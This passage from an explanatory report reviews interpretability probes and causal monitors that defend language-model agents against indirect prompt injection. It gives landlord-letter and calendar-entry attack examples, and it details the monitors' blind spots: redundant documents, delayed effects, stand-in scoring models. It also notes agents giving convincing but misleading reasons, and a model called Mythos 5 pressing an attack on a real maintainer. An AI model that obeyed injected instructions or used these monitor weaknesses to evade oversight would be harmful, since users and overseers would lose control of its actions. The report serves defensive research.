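A complete account of the weights is much harder to obtain for a large language model. Researchers usually trace a circuit for one behaviour or even one prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that the best-known traces, made on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, rely on measured effects and hold only for the prompt studied. Their own Sokoban account is based on the weights and applies to every input, but it covers a far smaller network.

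*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find such a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stay the same across inputs, but they consist of largely the same components even for unrelated tasks, so they reveal little about how the model performs a particular task. The paper's circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also differ between inputs for the same task, so they are too detailed to describe the task in general.

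When several circuits fit, the choice between them matters only if they function differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable in function, so an auditor could use any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, using only defensible options, and traced the effects through to a statement written for a regulator. The resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so two careful analysts could file different explanations of the same model.

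*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds for agents, explanations will be least definite for close decisions, which are often the ones investigators most want to understand.

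*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compresses each circuit into a short chain of internal representations, one per layer, and compares the chains. This makes comparison manageable but loses detail about how each layer works.

### Probes as live monitors

Finding a circuit takes too much analysis to do while an agent waits to act, but running a probe takes little computation. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, reading both parts of the plan on all 64 squares of one layer takes 2 × 64 × 160 = 20,480 multiplications. The network itself performs about 64 million per move, roughly estimated from its layer sizes, so the probes would add about 0.03 per cent. Most of the work comes earlier, in recording and labelling thousands of episodes.

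A probe can be useful for monitoring even when the network does not act on the information the probe detects, because a monitor needs only a reliable warning sign. Some failure detectors for vision-language-action models already use internal activations. In Sokoban, a warning 50 moves ahead would leave plenty of time to intervene.

The published scores do not measure how often such an alarm would be false. The F1 score of 86 per cent for box directions is an average over ordinary moves, and precision falls when the target event is rare. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming, but a monitor would have to cover those steps. The plan is also less reliable than usual when the agent begins to walk in circles. Blocking a bad plan by editing the activations would require repeated edits, since the agent tends to return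 to its preferred route once the edits stop.

Sokoban is also an easy case because researchers can label examples by watching where the agent goes. A developer who wants a probe for deception in a language-model agent needs examples in which the agent is known to be deceiving someone, and may have to stage them. The probe could then learn to recognise the staging and do well on staged tests without detecting deception anywhere else.

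## Can causal tests run live on language-model agents?

A causal test can run on a live language-model agent by changing the text the agent has read, rerunning a model and comparing the results. There is time for this because software can hold each tool call, such as sending an email or transferring money, until the test finishes. Unlike probes, the test doesn't need access to a network's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't share.

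The tests in this section guard against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the monthly rent payment. An attacker has added a paragraph to the letter claiming that the full text will appear only after a payment to a certain account. If the agent then proposes a payment, a monitor has to determine whether the user's request or the letter caused it.

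### Deleting one piece of text at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, proposed a direct test in February 2026. Their monitor runs only before privileged actions, meaning those with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending, writing or executing something. It deletes the user's request, puts it back, and then does the same with each document or tool result. The influence of a piece of text X on the proposed action Y is

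Δ(X) = log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)

where P is the probability that a model gives to the exact wording of the action. Suppose the log-probability of the payment is −1 with everything present, −1.2 without the user's request and −6 without the letter. The probabilities are then 37, 30 and 0.25 per cent. The request has an influence of 0.2 and the letter an influence of 5, so the monitor flags the letter.

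Long actions tend to produce larger differences, so CausalArmor divides each influence by n, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the action. It flags a document if

Δ(document)/n > Δ(request)/n − τ

At the default setting, τ = 0, the division does not affect the decision because n is the same on both sides. It matters when the developer raises τ to make the monitor stricter. With 20 tokens, the request scores 0.01 and a document with an influence of 0.1 scores 0.005. The monitor flags this document at τ = 0.01 but not at τ = 0.

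When the monitor raises an alarm, another language model rewrites the flagged document to remove instructions and keep facts, and the monitor blanks out any reasoning the agent has written since reading it. The agent then proposes a new action, which the published procedure carries out without a second check. Blanking the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75 to 0.29 per cent, because an agent that had already accepted a false claim sometimes acted on it even after the claim was removed.

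Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and on DoomArena, where another language model attacks a simulated shop's agent during the conversation. The AgentDojo attack figures below are averages over three kinds of attack:

| Test and agent | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence (%) | With CausalArmor (%) | Time compared with no defence | Attacks that succeeded: no defence (%) | With CausalArmor (%) |
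|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 56.3 | 1.30× | 17.2 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo, Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4 | 82.5 | 1.27× | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 86.6 | 1.22× | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 73.6 | 71.0 | 1.38× | 88.9 | 3.7 |

The two stronger agents completed noticeably fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, a drop of six or seven percentage points. PromptArmor, a defence that has a language model clean all outside text, caused a larger drop. With Gemini 3 Pro, it stopped nearly as many attacks, but the agent completed only 77.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. The cleaning therefore seems to provide most of the security, while the causal test limits how often the agent has to work from cleaned text.

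CausalArmor processes a nearly complete copy of the conversation for each document, so its computation grows with the number of documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows how to estimate every document's influence with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of documents. Its guarantee covers the accuracy of the scores, but not whether deleting a document is the right way to test its influence.

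### Rerunning the agent

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the outside text instead of deleting it. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes direct address into the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action. *AttriGuard* then reruns the agent on the rewritten text, keeping all its past actions the same.

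If the agent makes the same tool call again, the original call goes ahead. If it calls the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it no longer calls that tool, the system blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's request. In the landlord example, the agent should still adjust the rent, because the user asked for that, but should no longer propose the attacker's payment.

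With the defence, none of four fixed types of attack succeeded on AgentDojo against either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 17 per cent of the time against Gemini and 15 per cent against Llama. The defence raised the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 58 to 67 per cent and lowered Llama's from 60 to 54 per cent, though with only 92 tasks, some of both changes may be due to chance. The average task took about three times as long, rising from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds for Llama.

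With GPT-4.1 mini, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded when the rewriting only flattened structured data, and none did when it also changed direct address. Rewriting also loses useful information, so AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the causal test. When the agent worked from that text alone, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 71 to 62 per cent.

### Comparing several steps

An instruction may affect the agent's actions only several steps after the agent reads it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, therefore run a test each time a tool returns outside text, and compare the results over three consecutive steps. Each test compares the agent's next action under four conditions:

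| | Outside text as received | Instructions removed from outside text |
|---|---|---|
| User's request present | A | B |
| Request replaced by a probe question | C | D |

The probe question is whether the outside text tries to direct the agent, and to what action. The system uses the model's answer to find the passages to remove. It raises an alarm if both the proposed action appears in A but not B and the action the outside text calls for appears in C but not D. It can also raise one if the outside text gains influence over the three steps, if the user's request loses it, or if the agent proposes an action that an earlier probe traced to outside text.

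In one example, a user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains instructions to read and forward the user's email. At the first two steps, the probe finds the instructions, but the agent itself proposes to look up a contact and then create the event. It still proposes these actions when the instructions are removed, so the system raises no alarm. At the third step, the agent proposes to read the email. It doesn't propose this when the instructions are removed, so the system raises an alarm, cleans the calendar entry and lets the agent finish the task.

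Letting the agent continue from cleaned text after an alarm preserves much of its usefulness. On 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92 per cent of the users' requests when it continued and 55 per cent when an alarm ended the task. No attack succeeded in either version.

The comparison over time matters most when each action looks normal. Zhang and colleagues built 48 long tasks in which the attack made the agent read data outside the task, changing the basis of its message, but the agent still used the authorised tool to write to the authorised recipient. Seven of these attacks succeeded against the full system, and 43 succeeded without the comparison over time. However, the checks increased the average time for harmless AgentDojo tasks from 17 seconds to 38.

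### Different results for the same defences

Zhang and colleagues also tested the other two systems. These are their AgentDojo results for two of the three agents they used, in per cent:

| Defence | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: harmless tasks disturbed | Qwen3-Max: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-Max: harmless tasks disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 0 | 33.2 | 0 |
| CausalArmor | 12.2 | 57.7 | 12.0 | 66.0 |
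| AttriGuard | 4.2 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 23.7 |
| AgentSentry | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 4.1 |

CausalArmor let through about 12 per cent of attacks in this comparison, but well under 1 per cent in its developers' own AgentDojo tests. AttriGuard's rate also rose, from zero to between 4 and 7 per cent. The agents and attacks differed, and He and colleagues had left out 62 of 944 attack cases, mainly because the user had given the outside text full control over the action. Another team auditing CausalArmor found no released code for the part it needed and had to reconstruct it. AgentSentry's developers ran this comparison, so its ranking needs independent confirmation, but the results already differ enough that a near-zero figure from a system's developers is weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

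Tests that use fixed attacks also overstate how well these defences work, since attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often. Where attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even at AgentSentry's false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, though a false alarm here usually leads only to cleaned text and a delay.

### An effect on the output

Kim and colleagues call their scores causal in the limited sense that they measure how deleting a piece of text changes the probability of an action. This is an intervention on the model's input, and it does not identify the agent's reason or goal. The letter could have an influence of 5 because it contained an instruction to make the payment, or because it contained the account number for a payment that the user wanted.

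The score can also miss part of the letter's effect. Suppose the agent reads the letter, writes that a payment will unlock the full text, and proposes the payment two steps later. Deleting the letter leaves that sentence in the conversation, so the payment may remain likely and the letter may get a low score. The test measures the letter's direct effect with the agent's later reasoning held fixed, but an investigator would want the total effect. AttriGuard has the same limitation because it keeps past actions unchanged so that harmless differences in planning don't accumulate and look like signs of an attack. This limitation may help explain why, on the 96 long tasks that Zhang and colleagues built (including the 48 above), 37 attacks succeeded against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard.

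Deletion can also produce a conversation unlike anything the model normally receives. Without the user's request, the agent appears to be working for no purpose, and the model's probabilities may reveal little about the real situation. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests a gentler change, keeping all the text and switching only its source label from trusted to untrusted. Across five models, this changed the chosen tool or one of its details in 5.4 per cent of cases where the text competed with the right choice. It corrected a mistake in 4.0 per cent of cases and introduced one in 1.2 per cent. The conversation stays natural, but the test measures the effect of the label rather than that of the document, which could drive an action under either label.

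Repeated information can also hide a message's influence, as with the two obstacle sensors that could each make a robot brake. For example, an email and a reply that quotes it may contain the same sentence. If the log-probability of an action is −1.1 when either message is removed alone but −6 when both are removed, each message has an influence of only 0.1, less than the request's 0.2, so CausalArmor would flag neither. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural failure of methods that score one piece of context at a time.

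Measurements on documents with text and images are consistent with this. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page to find the source of an answer and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68 per cent of the 115 questions whose answer appeared once, but only 37 per cent of the 30 whose answer appeared more than once. Deleting documents in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of documents.

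A low score may also mean that the model could have supplied the content from its training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this possibility to separate the influence of the context from that of training. If an agent would pay an overdue bill without being asked, deleting the user's request changes little, so even a harmless invoice could have more influence than the user.

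### A stand-in for the agent

CausalArmor calculates its scores with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, because many commercial models do not provide the probabilities it needs. The scores therefore measure how much deleting a document changes the probability that Gemma gives to the agent's action. If something in a document affects the agent but not Gemma, the document's score may be too low.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of models whose sizes differed tenfold. They could not compare stand-ins with Gemini 3 Pro directly, so they measured how many attacks succeeded and how long tasks took with stand-ins of different sizes. Models above 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks. This supports using a stand-in in a defence, but it is weak evidence that its scores match the agent's. A stand-in that flagged every document would also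 stop most attacks, and only the longer running time would reveal the problem. AttriGuard and AgentSentry rerun the agent itself, so they don't depend on a stand-in's scores, but this is one reason they are slower.

### When a document should drive the action

The most serious objection is that many legitimate tasks depend on outside text, so a document can strongly influence an action that the user requested. For example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. If the number has ten digits and the model has no other information about them, its chance of guessing the number is 1 in 10 billion. Deleting the lookup result then lowers the log-probability of the correct transfer by about 23, far more than the 5 in the landlord example.

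*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 matched cases. Each pair kept the action and the user's permission the same but moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. According to a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, this made the action look more suspicious in all 24 cases, with either of two models doing the scoring. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score moved by 1.18 on average. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying someone else, moved it by only 0.53.

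Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, so the score still gave some information about attacks. But when Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid flagging any authorised action, the score caught only 25 per cent of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5 per cent with Gemma. They built the cases to isolate this problem, so the figures do not show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

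AttriGuard did poorly on matched actions too. It blocked 47 per cent of authorised calls and 36 per cent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard passes a call without further review if it exactly matches the rerun, as 138 of 240 unauthorised calls did but only 70 of 240 authorised ones. The later review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it received, but it received fewer of them.

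The results were better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block. They ran 14 tasks five times each with outside text that contradicted the user. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After 12 of 13 blocks on unauthorised proposals, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It failed to do so after each of the nine blocks on authorised proposals. A false alarm can therefore prevent the agent from completing the user's task, even when the system is meant to let the agent continue.

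Ahad and colleagues conclude that a defence has to check authority separately from influence. For the transfer, it must check that the recipient is still Alice, wherever her account number came from. This check does not verify the number itself. As He and colleagues acknowledge, attribution cannot establish that a document is genuine when the user lets it decide something important.

### The agent's stated reasons

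Reading what the agent writes before it acts requires no reruns and can reveal an attack. In the landlord example, from a test by Kim and colleagues, the agent wrote that the file was in preview mode and that it had to send a transaction to unlock the file. Anyone reading this would have known that the letter caused the payment.

He and colleagues nevertheless consider it unsafe to ask an agent to explain its own actions, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions can also give a convincing reason for following them. The stated reason may also be incomplete. For example, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as a simulated character, but evidence that he was real did not stop its attack.

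Evidence from 2026 on whether stated reasons match actions comes from driving models. Yu and colleagues found that one such model did not follow about a quarter of its own reliable justifications. Its justifications were least reliable where it had to infer more about the scene. Of those about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes. These rates may not apply to agents that use software, because a tool call is easier to compare with a written reason than a path on a road is.

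Even a reason that matches the action may have played no part in producing it. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation that altered the written reasoning of two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION. The changes affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove, but ORION's reasoning had no causal role. A developer can run the same test on a software agent by editing its reasoning before the tool call, but has to repeat the test for each model.
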